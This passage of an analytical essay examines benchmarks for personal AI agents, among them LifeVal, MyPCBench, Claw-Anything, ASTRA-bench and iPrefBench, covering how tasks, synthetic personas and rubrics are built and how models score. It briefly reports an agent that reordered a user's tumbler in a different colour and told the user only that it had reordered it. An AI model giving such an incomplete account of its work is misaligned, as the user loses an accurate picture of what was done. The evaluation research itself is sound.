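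"Traveling" and "eating and drinking" make up only about $31 billion of the $1,746 billion total, or 1.8%, but this doesn't show that benchmark designers are wasting their time on flights and restaurants. Time-use categories describe what a person is doing, so "traveling" covers time on the move, not time spent booking a trip. Someone might book a trip or a table while "comparison shopping" or on the telephone, so the table doesn't give a value for booking. The survey also lists ordering a takeaway dinner as an example of useful help.

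### How far to trust the values

The trillion-dollar figure is best used to rank activities. The listed categories add up to about $6,360 a year per respondent, but respondents considered one activity at a time and didn't have to fit the total into a household budget. The categories also overlap. For example, a call to a plumber could belong under telephone calls to household services or home repair, and a respondent might reasonably have offered to pay for help with both.

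Yang and colleagues compared the ranking with consumer spending, the wages of related occupations and how people felt during each activity. The match was moderate, with these measures accounting for about 40% of the variation (R² of about 0.4). They suggest that willingness to pay captures something that spending and wages don't, and give the good example of financial management, which can have large consequences while costing little. However, random error in people's guesses would also lower the match, and the comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

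The checks also removed more than half of the survey's respondents. This was probably better than keeping answers from people who had misunderstood the question, but the recruitment targets no longer guarantee that the remaining 1,826 resemble the population. People who struggled with a long description of an imaginary assistant may also struggle with insurance forms, so the survey may underrepresent people who need help with such tasks.

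Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A family that cannot afford food might gain a lot from a completed application for food aid, but be able to pay only a few dollars for it. Under the allocation rule, a family with more money and a less pressing need has more influence on which tasks enter the benchmark. Government services and civic obligations come to $46 billion, or 2.6% of the total, even though Yang and colleagues cite research showing that paperwork keeps eligible households from claiming benefits.

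Assuming a perfect assistant changes how activities rank as well as their total value. People may value help with investments or a parent's medicines very highly if the assistant never makes mistakes. But they would have to check a real agent's work carefully, and after checking and fixing it, the net benefit could be smaller than for a more routine chore.

Uncommon tasks are the most likely to be left out, because Yang and colleagues removed activities "not elsewhere classified", the headings time-use researchers use for anything that fits nowhere else. The removal seems incomplete, since two such entries, for a child's education and for homework, still appear among their sample activities. They also removed work, which OpenAI covers in a separate benchmark called GDPval. Their tasks can therefore include the consultant's household bills but not her expense claims, although she may keep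 both on the same laptop.

Rounding then removed the smallest categories, because an activity needed 1/800 of the total value, or roughly $8 a year per respondent, to get one task. Rounding reduced the total from 800 tasks to 702, so the excluded categories held at most 98/800 of the value, about 12%, assuming the remaining categories lost nothing to rounding. That is a small share of the money, but it could include many different activities.

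As with the Good–Turing rule, the result also depends on how finely the researchers divided activities into categories. An activity worth $14 a year gets one task, but if the researchers had split it into two activities worth $7 each, neither would get any. Testers could avoid this by drawing some tasks at random from all the small categories combined, so that a rare activity could still be selected.

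Yang and colleagues acknowledge that historical diaries may miss newer tasks, and that an English-language survey centred on the United States may miss what people need elsewhere. The survey also only partly solves the problem with logs. People can put a price on help with activities they would never have thought to delegate, but only if those activities are listed, and they have to imagine what an assistant could do.

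### Rubrics from people who have done the task

After choosing its categories, OpenAI recruited people with first-hand experience to write the tasks. Most came from existing pools of task writers, but OpenAI also searched blogs and social media for people who knew niche subjects such as removing mould. Each writer had to have completed the task several times and lived with the results for more than a year. The writers supplied the request, the background and the rubric, and agreed to share their ChatGPT history after OpenAI had removed identifying details.

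This differs from ACE, where a professional decides what a persona would want. For example, a mother might choose a nursery for its garden and find within months that the drive there mattered more. She can write a criterion about the drive because she knows how the choice turned out, whereas a childcare expert could only write down what usually matters to parents.

Her hindsight could also make the test unfair, because an agent can't know about the drive if her old conversations mention only the garden. LifeVal's reviewers guarded against this. Another task writer checked each task for accuracy and realism, a trained reviewer checked that the information provided was enough to complete it, and a third person signed it off. Meanwhile, a model attempted the task and a second model sorted the failures by cause, so that people could repair faulty rubrics. A criterion about the drive could pass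 review only if the agent had some way to learn about it.

Even a rubric written by the person whose task it is will leave out tacit preferences, such as the consultant's rule about coffee. Requiring experience with the task also excludes first-timers, who may need help more and want a different kind of help.

Some of the requests are already quite specific. 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese news article, reproduces several. One person wants three candidates for a full-time nanny who knows first aid, doesn't smoke and charges $25 to $30 an hour. Another wants a flight from Chicago to Geneva on March 9 with at most one stop, paid for with card points, which makes a familiar booking task depend on that person's account. A third, who had brain cancer 26 years ago, asks for a summary of the medical records and a list of questions for a new doctor.

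The agent works in a simulated environment with the websites and accounts the task requires. It can search the writer's whole ChatGPT history, except for conversations the writer archived or deleted. A judge based on GPT-5.6 then marks each criterion, using the agent's answer, any files the agent made and a record of what changed in the environment. A second judge gives a score of zero if the agent used internal connections that a real website would not expose.

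### The scores

OpenAI evaluated five of its own models on 169 tasks. 박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, extracted these figures from the data behind OpenAI's chart. All are for the "xhigh" setting, in which the model reasons at length:

| Model | Release | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
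| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

These are average rewards, not success rates, so GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% does not mean that it finished four tasks in five. OpenAI averaged the rewards over several attempts at each task and then over the tasks.

Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 was the only model that sometimes ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Yang and colleagues attribute later gains to better training in using browsers, computers and connected accounts. Incorrect information or advice was the most stable kind of failure across all five models. GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it could not find or verify something. Users would usually prefer such a report to a confident mistake, but they would still have to finish the job themselves.

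With an even longer reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 reached 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra reached 82.5% at $20.04. Even at the lower price, one attempt costs more than the average respondent would pay for a year of perfect help with the smallest categories that received a task.

The last increase in the table, from 80.0% to 80.6%, is too small to show that GPT-6 Astra is better at personal tasks. OpenAI calculated its 95% confidence intervals by resampling the scores from repeated attempts at the same tasks. These intervals show how much a score might change if the model tried those tasks again, but not how much it might change with a different set of 169 tasks. ACE resamples the tasks, so its intervals are suited to a claim about consumer tasks in general.

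The 169 tasks also can't reproduce the planned distribution. If each of the 148 categories had one task, only 21 tasks would remain to reflect that some categories are worth far more than others. So either some categories have no task or the weights are much more even than the survey implied. OpenAI counts each task equally, so the score is not an average weighted by what people would pay. It also doesn't estimate how much of everyday life an agent can handle, because the reviewers checked that tasks were difficult enough.

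To check GPT-5.6 as a judge, 17 human trainers graded GPT-5.5's attempts at 30 tasks. Their mean grade was 83.61%, against 84.20% from GPT-5.6, and the correlation between human and model grades was r = 0.864. The agreement is good, although with 30 tasks a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.73 to 0.93. GPT-5.6 also graded its own attempts, but the check didn't include any of those, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 is too generous to itself. The trainers used the same rubrics as the judge, so the comparison shows that GPT-5.6 applies a rubric much as people do, but not that the rubric contains everything the person cared about.

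OpenAI has used LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve, so the scores may rise faster than performance on personal tasks that it doesn't measure. An outside group could check this with new tasks or other companies' models, but 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, notes that the full task set and the grading code are not public. The published examples are also atypical. 杨 lists scores of 93.1% for finding a nursery, 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes, all well above the best overall average.

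### Finding a fact in someone's past conversations

In LifeVal's most informative experiment for personal agents, which is in the appendix, Yang and colleagues tested whether models use what they can find out about a person. A writer's personal information could be in past ChatGPT conversations, in the memories ChatGPT had saved, or in "additional task context", a written supplement for whatever the agent could not find elsewhere.

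The researchers ran one model on the tasks with all the material, then changed what it was given. Removing the supplement lowered the score substantially, while removing the conversations and memories had a much smaller effect. In another run, they moved the facts from the supplement into past conversations. This lowered the score about as much as removing the supplement.

They also looked at criteria that depended on a fact from only one of the three places. The model met 33.3% of those that relied on past conversations, 47.8% of those that relied on memories and 55.8% of those that relied on the supplement. The criteria were different, and those based on conversations may have been harder anyway, so the gap between the first and last figures doesn't prove that conversations are harder to use. The run with inserted facts is better evidence, because the rate for the same type of criterion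 fell from 55.8% to 41.5% when the researchers moved the facts from the supplement into conversations.

Even the 33.3% may overstate the model's ability. The researchers examined the conversation-based criteria that the model met on every attempt. In each case, the model could have found the fact elsewhere in the task or guessed it from the title of a conversation, so none of these successes showed that it had found something by reading what the person wrote.

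Judging from the logs, this is probably because the model searched for exact words. In one attempt, it searched the files and conversations for terms such as "graduate assistant", "student loan" and "registration", which would find a fact only if the person had used one of those terms. A language model can recognise a related term, but only after it has opened the message.

A high LifeVal score therefore depends in large part on a supplement that somebody wrote for the test. Outside the test, the user would have to write it. The tasks can still be idiosyncratic, since the right nursery or nanny differs from person to person. But an agent that does well when somebody has written down the relevant facts may do much worse when it has to find them.

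LifeVal also includes little of the variety that researchers have found in how people store their information. If the consultant wrote a task about her household bills, the agent could read all her conversations with ChatGPT and any files she attached. It would not see her own folders unless she rebuilt them for the test, even though the last fifty bills there make her naming scheme obvious.

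## Testing an agent inside one person's accounts and files

To test an agent on the consultant's folders, testers need a computer with those folders and the email, calendar and bank account that refer to the same trips and clients. In 2026, several research groups built such computers for fictional people.

In *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) filled a Linux desktop with the records of one persona, Michael Scott, who manages a branch of a paper company in the American television comedy *The Office*. The desktop has 17 web applications that imitate real products, such as Gmail and Airbnb, under made-up names. Michael is already logged in to all of them. The records include 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events, 402 food-delivery orders and a browser history of 10,746 page visits.

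### How to fill a computer with one life

The work starts with a persona specification, a structured text file with sixteen sections on subjects such as Michael's contacts, finances, routines, trips and taxes. A generator then reads the file and writes the records. Its several small programs separately fill the web applications, mailbox, calendar, browser and document folders.

Separate programs could easily contradict each other, for example by dating a hotel charge a week before the stay. To prevent this, the specification lists events that should appear in several applications, and every program works from the same entry. Michael's trip to Philadelphia appears as a block in his calendar, two card charges at his bank and three emails in a folder called Travel, and he mentions it in his chats. The accommodation site has the booking, the airline site has two boarding passes, and the browser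 history shows that he looked up the hotel.

In one task, the agent has to work out the total cost of a trip. It must match the booking with the card charges, because it may count the hotel twice if it adds up every amount it finds. A test with data in only one application couldn't check for this mistake. The applications also stay consistent with each other while the agent works. If it orders dinner, a charge appears at the bank and a confirmation arrives in the inbox.

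Some inconsistencies are deliberate. In one task, Michael has been telling people that he earns $160,000 and asks the agent to compare this with his tax form. In another, he thinks his sent mail is in a folder called "new", and the rubric requires the agent to find the real folder and point out the mistake.

Once the desktop is complete, the testers save a snapshot, an exact copy of the whole machine, and restore it before every task. Otherwise, if one agent sent $100 to Michael's colleague Pam, the next would start with a smaller balance. Given the same specification and reference date, the generator produces identical files on any machine.

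### What the filters remove

The tasks began as requests in the OpenClaw community's group chat on Discord. Jang and colleagues read 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased requests. They dropped a request if it closely resembled one they had kept, if an agent couldn't carry it out inside a resettable virtual machine (a simulated computer), or if it needed an application outside their set of 17. That left 184 requests (6.7%), which they rewrote as tasks to fit Michael's friends, restaurants and accounts.

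The researchers don't report how many requests each filter removed, so that percentage doesn't show how much of the long tail remains. The 184 tasks could cover anywhere from less than a tenth of the kinds of request, if almost none of the 2,565 missing requests were near-duplicates, to almost every kind, if nearly all were.

Removing duplicates does the least harm, because it keeps one example of each kind of request and gives rare kinds the same weight as common ones. However, the success rate no longer estimates how often an agent would satisfy OpenClaw users. A tester would also need the duplicates to make a Good–Turing estimate of unseen requests.

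The virtual-machine filter removes requests such as calling someone's mother, and probably also those that involve a device in the home. A high score is therefore not evidence that an agent can complete tasks that require action outside the computer.

Limiting the test to 17 applications probably reduces coverage of rare requests the most. An application is more likely to be included if many requests need it, so the filter tends to remove requests that need something unusual, such as a local clinic's website. The earlier example of reclaiming sales tax on a foreign hotel bill would probably be removed, because the benchmark's tax application handles Michael's American return. The researchers chose the applications partly by reading the same requests, which should have improved coverage of common needs but not of rare ones. Publishing the reason for each rejection would be an easy way to let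 others measure the loss.

The rewriting also changes who decides what a good result is. The OpenClaw user who made the request knew what would have satisfied them, but in MyPCBench a coding agent drafted each rubric, and at least two of the researchers tried the task and checked the criteria.

### The six types of task

Jang and colleagues group the tasks by what the agent must do with Michael's data. The last two columns give the partial scores of two models in June 2026:

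| Type | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded action | 64 | Send Pam $100, after checking that she is among Michael's contacts | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Multi-step orchestration | 48 | Revive a fan club by finding recruits, drafting an invitation and scheduling a watch party | 76.6% | 32.5% |
| Cross-source reconciliation | 25 | Work out whether Michael can afford two Caribbean trips four weeks apart | 76.1% | 57.7% |
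| Aggregation and reporting | 23 | Rank the people he sends money to in a spreadsheet | 81.9% | 34.5% |
| Personal lookup | 13 | Find his airline loyalty tier and his miles | 83.8% | 61.2% |
| Pattern inference | 11 | Work out what he usually tips on food deliveries | 94.7% | 59.1% |

Pattern inference comes closest to testing tacit preferences, because no file states the habit. The researchers list it among the hardest task types, yet Claude Opus 4.6 did better on it than on any other type, fully solving nine of the 11 tasks. One likely reason is that Michael asks what his habit is, so the agent knows that there is a pattern and roughly where to look. The consultant's agent would not get this kind of hint about her coffee.

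Some bounded actions also depend on the person's habits. In one, Michael asks for his usual from the restaurant chain Chili's, and the agent has to work out the dish from his past orders. The task is idiosyncratic because another customer's usual would be different.

### Marking the work

The tasks have 1,191 criteria in total, with three to 13 per task. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, grades one criterion at a time. It receives the instruction, the agent's full list of actions and the screenshots from the attempt, and outputs "success" or "failure".

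The partial score for a task is Σ wᵣsᵣ, where wᵣ is the weight of criterion r, and sᵣ is 1 if the agent met that criterion and 0 if it didn't. The weights in each task add up to 1.

An agent fails a task if it misses a single criterion, so it can fail over something the user doesn't care about. In one task, Michael asks whether his week is busier in the morning or the evening. The rubric gives 22% of the marks for reading the calendar on the screen. An agent that counted the same events correctly from the calendar's files would fail, even though it could answer Michael's question.

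This affects some models more than others. The two Claude models often read data through the command line or a browser console and then finished without using the application. Sometimes they deserved to lose marks because Michael had asked for a change they never made. In other cases, they may have lost marks under the rubric only because of how they did the task.

### Scores since June 2026

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3%. Of the 22 tasks that involve seven or more applications, Opus solved eight (36%) and GPT-5.5 solved one (4.5%). These figures are rough because each model attempted each task only once, but Opus's success rate did fall steadily from 66% on single-application tasks as the number of applications increased.

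Jang and colleagues sorted 884 missed criteria from all six models by cause. In 354 cases the agent stopped too early, and in 323 it never opened an application that the task required. It invented a fact about Michael in only 31. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in finishing long tasks rather than in adapting to a person, though the two overlap, because some of the unopened applications may have contained information about his habits.

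Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official ranking as of July 15, with Claude Opus 4.8 first at 62.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.4%. The Opus 4.8 score comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which allowed 200 turns instead of 100 but no command line. The paper's own model, also called Qwen-CUA, fully solved 58.7% of the tasks. Hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if Michael cancelled a holiday three days before the flight, were especially hard. Opus 4.8 earned 61.1% partial credit on the nine tasks of this kind but fully solved none.

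The ranking also gives models from the original study different scores, with no explanation. GPT-5.5 rises from 29.3% to 45.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 39.1% to 50.5%. Sonnet's average number of steps is 45.8 in both places, which suggests that the same attempts were marked again, perhaps with corrected rubrics. If so, the change in marking raised Sonnet's score by 11 points, which is more than the gap of less than seven points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

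### A persona from television

Michael Scott is a convenient choice because his inbox contains no real person's secrets, and the coding agents that filled his desktop could draw on *The Office* for his friends, routines and running jokes.

The models under test may also know the show. They could know who Pam and Jim are without opening an application, and could imitate Michael's style in a message to his staff without reading any he has sent. They are less likely to know his bank balance or usual tip, because those come from the generator. Familiarity could therefore raise scores on only some tasks. It could also mislead an agent that trusts its memory of a character over the records on the desktop.

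A tester could measure the effect by giving Michael and his friends new names and running the same tasks again. The generator makes this fairly easy, since a new persona needs only a new specification file. But the generator's random choices depend on the persona's name, so the tester would have to keep the original starting value. Otherwise the new persona would also have different data, which could spoil the comparison.

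A comic character also has unusually strong habits. Michael buys "World's Best Boss" mugs in bulk, which is an easy pattern to find. His filing may also be too consistent. All three emails about Philadelphia are in his Travel folder, but many of Boardman and Sasse's participants would probably have filed the booking and left the rest in the inbox.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose depth over variety in MyPCBench. *iPrefBench* (2026) also relies on one persona, with 3,051 past events. A benchmark with only one person can't show how much an agent's score would change for somebody else.

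### Months of simulated events

*Claw-Anything* (May 2026) starts with a pool of personas, each a short sketch. One is Abdullah Rashid, an engineer on a Saudi construction project who numbers the lessons from each job in a leather notebook. In every round of the simulation, a program draws an event from a prepared collection. A language model then adapts the event to Abdullah, writes the emails, calendar entries and activity logs that would result, and adds details to his profile.

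Some events set up a problem, such as a group chat revealing a conflict that doesn't appear in the calendar. Others are noise, such as an email that Abdullah drafts and discards or a note he writes and deletes. After selected rounds, the program saves the state of this world, and a language model writes a task, a reference solution and a checking program. People reviewed the final 200 tasks.

The result is much larger than most earlier tests of this kind. A task involves 10.1 services on average, and the records and logs contain about 192,000 words and cover more than three months. In 50 of the tasks, the agent must also operate a simulated Android phone. Marking depends mainly on the outcome, so an agent that gets the right answer in an unexpected way still passes, unlike in MyPCBench's calendar task.

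GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, passed 34.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given three attempts at each task, it passed 53.5% at least once and 20.0% every time. If every task had the same 34.5% chance of success on each attempt, these figures would be about 72% and 4%. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, with some that GPT-5.5 passes reliably and many that it hardly ever passes. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed only 37% all three times, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability.

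Scores fell as the researchers added more history, services, irrelevant events and contradictions to the simulated world. On a set of tasks that depend on the activity logs, the pass rate was 21.0% with the logs and zero without them. Those tasks therefore require the user history, but this result doesn't show that the simulated histories resemble real ones.

One result gives some reason to doubt the resemblance. The researchers trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 1,500 successful attempts in other environments from the same generator. Its pass rate rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, almost level with GPT-5.5. The training personas were different from the test personas, so the model had not memorised the test personas' answers. It may have become better at personal work in general or learned how this generator builds its puzzles. Testing it in environments from another source would help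 distinguish these explanations.

### Two weeks of events with many questions

*ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, starts with invented events in a person's life and derives the records from them. A visit to the theatre might produce a calendar invitation, a confirmation email and some text messages. One language model drafted these records, and others criticised, revised and checked them. People then wrote requests about the events, making 2,413 scenarios in all.

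The scenarios are less varied than you might expect from that number. They draw on 111 events and 622 records, so there are about 22 scenarios per event. The data belongs to four or five personas (the researchers give both numbers) and covers about 14 days for each, which is too short to show that the consultant's colleague files his expenses once a quarter.

ASTRA-bench has a feature that the other two could usefully copy. Besides milestones the agent should reach, it defines "minefields", which are actions the agent must avoid, such as deleting an unrelated calendar event. Taking any of these actions reduces the milestone score to zero. That penalty reflects the potential harm to someone's real accounts better than the loss of one criterion out of seven.

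In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average task completion score, 0.911 out of 1, and scored 0.883 on the scenarios that require combining the most information. These scores are averages of graded marks, so they can't be compared with the success rates elsewhere.

| | MyPCBench | Claw-Anything | ASTRA-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 1, from television | a pool of invented people | 4 or 5 invented people |
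| Data | about 42,000 database rows | about 192,000 words per task | 622 records in all |
| Tasks | 184 | 200 | 2,413 |
| Source of the requests | OpenClaw users, rewritten | a language model, checked by people | human writers |
| Main measure | every criterion met | correct outcome | average completion, milestones and minefields |

Xiu and colleagues found that models were better at retrieving information than at using it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.95 for retrieving the right records but 0.84 for filling in the details of an action, such as the time and guests for a new event. Similarly, agents in *Claw-Anything* most often failed by identifying the relevant facts but not acting on them correctly.

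By contrast, the agent in LifeVal, which uses people's real conversations, often failed to find the facts at all. The tests differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be who wrote the text. A language model that writes an email about a theatre visit will probably mention the theatre, so a search for that word will find it. A real message might say only "running late, save me a seat", which the same search would miss.

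### Real lives or reproducible ones

The strongest argument for synthetic data is that agents can act on it. To test whether an agent can send money, cancel flights and delete messages, testers have to let it do those things, and every model has to start from the same state. Once one model has cancelled a real flight, the next model can't be tested on the same booking. The builders of synthetic data also know the right answer, because they created the event, and they can change one thing at a time, as the noise experiments did.

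Other people can then check and reuse the work. Outsiders can object to MyPCBench's calendar criterion only because the rubrics are public. In October 2026, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* used ASTRA-bench to test agents trained in a different environment. It counted a run as successful if its similarity to the reference milestones was at least 0.8. Readers can dispute that threshold and recalculate the results with another.

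Real mailboxes can't be shared in this way. The consultant could agree to share hers, but it also contains messages from clients, colleagues and relatives who haven't agreed. If she changed her mind after publication, she couldn't retrieve the copies. Redaction is only a partial solution, because it can remove the evidence of the habit being tested. Her rule about coffee depends on which client paid for dinner, so nobody could detect it in a file without the clients' names.

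Real data is useful because it contains habits nobody thought to include. Everything regular about Michael comes from a specification, a program or a writer's joke, so an agent that works out his usual tip has found a number that a designer chose or a random number generator produced. A specification based on the consultant's description of herself would omit her coffee rule, because she doesn't know she has it. Xiu and colleagues concede that synthetic records can't fully capture the noise and idiosyncrasy of real ones, and suggest adding redacted real logs. A real person, unlike Michael, can also look at work that passed every check and say it is wrong.

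Synthetic data is clearly better for comparing how well agents operate many applications, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent will suit a particular person. Testers could find out how much weaker by also testing agents on real data. Several volunteers could let a few agents work on private copies of their accounts and publish only the scores. If the agents ranked in the same order as on a synthetic benchmark, that benchmark would deserve more trust. If an agent did well on Michael's desktop but badly on the volunteers', the generator would be missing something important. The volunteers would still need simulated banks and airlines for the agents to act on, and the companies behind the models would receive the volunteers' data unless the models ran on the volunteers' own machines.

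## What an agent should infer and what it should ask

Even a complete copy of someone's accounts doesn't contain everything an agent needs. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but not how many people are coming tomorrow or when they want to eat. If it guesses, it may book a table for two when five people are coming. If it asks about every detail, including the restaurant, it saves the user little work.

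*iPrefBench*, which researchers at Apple and Ohio State University published in October 2026, tests whether agents can tell these details apart. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent receives a dated list of Jordan's 3,051 past events in plain language.

Every request leaves something out, and the researchers labelled each missing detail as either something the agent can infer from the history or something it can learn only by asking. In 76 of the tasks, the agent has to ask about at least one detail. In 35, the agent must apply a preference in one app when the evidence for it is in another. For example, restaurant ratings in one app might show which restaurant to book in another.

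A language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks. If the agent asks for the time, Jordan gives the time and doesn't mention the party size, though a real person might well give both. The researchers checked 89 of these exchanges and found that 86 followed the rules.

In some tasks, Jordan's usual choice is no longer the right answer, for one of three reasons:

- The request contradicts the habit (11 tasks). Jordan normally takes the cheapest ride but asks for a premium one for a special trip.
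- The habit has changed (10 tasks). Most of Jordan's past flights were in window seats, but the recent ones were all in aisle seats.
- The usual choice is unavailable (13 tasks). The agent should tell Jordan, then pick an acceptable alternative or stop.

### Recall and precision of questions

For each task t, let Uₜ be the set of ask-only details and Qₜ the list of separate pieces of information that the agent requested. Let Eₜ be the set of ask-only details that those requests covered. Then, adding up over all tasks:

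Recall = Σ|Eₜ| ÷ Σ|Uₜ|

Precision = Σ|Eₜ| ÷ Σ|Qₜ|

Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent elicited, and precision is the share of its requests that elicited a new detail. An LLM judge splits the agent's messages into requests. "What time, and for how many?" counts as two requests, while asking the user to choose between three restaurants counts as one. A repeated question adds to Qₜ but not to Eₜ.

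The restaurant request has two details that the agent can learn only by asking, the time and the party size. Suppose the agent asks for the restaurant and the time. It has asked for one of the two details, so recall is 1/2, and one of its two questions was useful, so precision is also 1/2. Asking for the party size as well would raise recall to 1 and precision to 2/3. An agent that never asks anything has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined.

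The researchers score the result of each task separately. Action criteria cover whether the agent did what Jordan asked, such as making a reservation, and personalization criteria cover whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size.

### Why completed bookings still fail the user

| Agent | Full success | Action criteria | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall | Precision |
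|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
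| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the action criteria but fully succeeded on only 47.7% of the tasks. Part of the gap exists because full success requires meeting every criterion of both kinds. A task has about two action criteria on average, so if misses were independent, an agent that met 91.6% of them would complete all the actions in about 84% of tasks. Most of the remaining drop, from 84% to 47.7%, must come from choosing the wrong details for Jordan.

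The rounded percentages in the table fit a total of 113 ask-only details. If that total is right, 50 of Opus's 76 requests were useful and 26 were needless, and it never asked about the other 63 details. Its instructions were to ask instead of guessing when a detail mattered and the history didn't settle it. Its questions were almost always clear and answerable, so its weakness was in recognising when to ask.

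Agents also got some ask-only details right without asking. Kimi K3 learned 15.9% of these details by asking but got 39.3% right. The two figures use different averages, so the difference only roughly measures lucky guesses. The researchers tried to prevent them by choosing answers that differed from each app's default.

They also read every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. When asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", one agent left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged and never considered that Jordan might want different ones. In another task, an agent noticed that it didn't know how many friends were sharing a ride, assumed there were at most four people and booked a car with one seat too few. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered asking and then argued against it.

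Agents made similar mistakes when drawing inferences from the history. One agent never noticed that Jordan usually chooses a bar seat at a Japanese restaurant. Another recorded a run as Jordan's "usual morning workout", although Jordan had switched to cycling in the past month.

More history helped Qwen3.8-27B infer details but made it worse at asking about the ones it should have asked about. It got 35% of inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and the full history brought no further gain. Its recall of the details to ask about fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full history. An agent that knows a lot about a person may too readily assume it knows what that person wants next.

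Agents were more willing to ask when something visibly blocked them, and asked 2.3 times as many questions when the usual choice was unavailable. But they didn't always ask when they should have. One agent was reordering Jordan's cream-coloured tumbler, found that colour unavailable and bought it in Rose Quartz, though Jordan would have accepted black. It told Jordan that it had reordered the tumbler and didn't mention the colour.

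### Asking before starting

The researchers then added a clarification phase for two of the agents. Before using the phone, the agent reads the request and the history, lists the details it can't settle, and asks about each one. The last column below gives the number of needless requests, calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Agent | Full success | Recall | Precision | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
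| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 19 |
| with clarification phase | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 130 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 10 |
| with clarification phase | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 50 |

With the extra phase, Sonnet completed 19 more tasks and made 111 more needless requests, or about six for each extra success. Qwen made between three and four for each extra success. Many users would accept this trade despite the lower precision, since six quick questions probably take less time than sorting out a flight on the wrong dates, and Sonnet still averaged fewer than two requests per task. The phase made much less difference to inferable details. Sonnet got about 74% of them right with or without it, and Qwen rose from 62.1% to 66.0%.

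Simply forcing an agent to ask something doesn't work as well. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users reworded standard web tasks in their own way, leaving out some requirements and adding others. The agents had no user history, so they had to learn about each user from the conversation. The nine models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions, only 24% of which were about a requirement the user had left out.

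When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion on these reworded requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. One reason asking didn't help is that missing information caused only some of the losses. Across all nine models, in 17.1% of the cases where rewording lowered the score, agents lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. The phase in *iPrefBench* also gave agents more direction, since it had them look for every gap instead of asking any one question.

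### Requirements that carry over

Once the user has supplied a detail that only they know, the agent may be able to infer it in later tasks. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with five simulated professionals: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each gives the agent 20 tasks in separate sessions, with files and memory carried over. If the user explains a file format and naming convention in one session, the agent should follow both in a later one without asking again. The consultant's habit of starting receipt names with the date would suit this kind of test.

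The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden intents, which are requirements missing from the opening request. The agent may satisfy an intent without being told, ask a focused question about it, or do neither, in which case the simulated user eventually supplies it. Proactivity is the share of intents that the agent satisfies without being told or asks about. If a task has five hidden intents and the agent satisfies two, asks about one and leaves two for the user to supply, its proactivity is 60%. Completeness is the share of items on a separate checklist that the final work meets.

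A passive agent can still produce decent work because the user eventually explains everything. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 61.6% on completeness but only 43.1% on proactivity. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness score, at 67.6%.

To measure how much earlier sessions help, the researchers ran only the last task from each group of two or three related tasks. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5. In this test, remembering earlier sessions mainly spared the user from repeating things.

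The proactivity score has no equivalent of precision. An agent could get full marks by asking a focused question about every hidden intent, including the naming convention that the user explained last week. The tested models elicited only 8% to 12% of intents by asking, but a developer who trained an agent to raise this score could end up with one that asks far too many questions.

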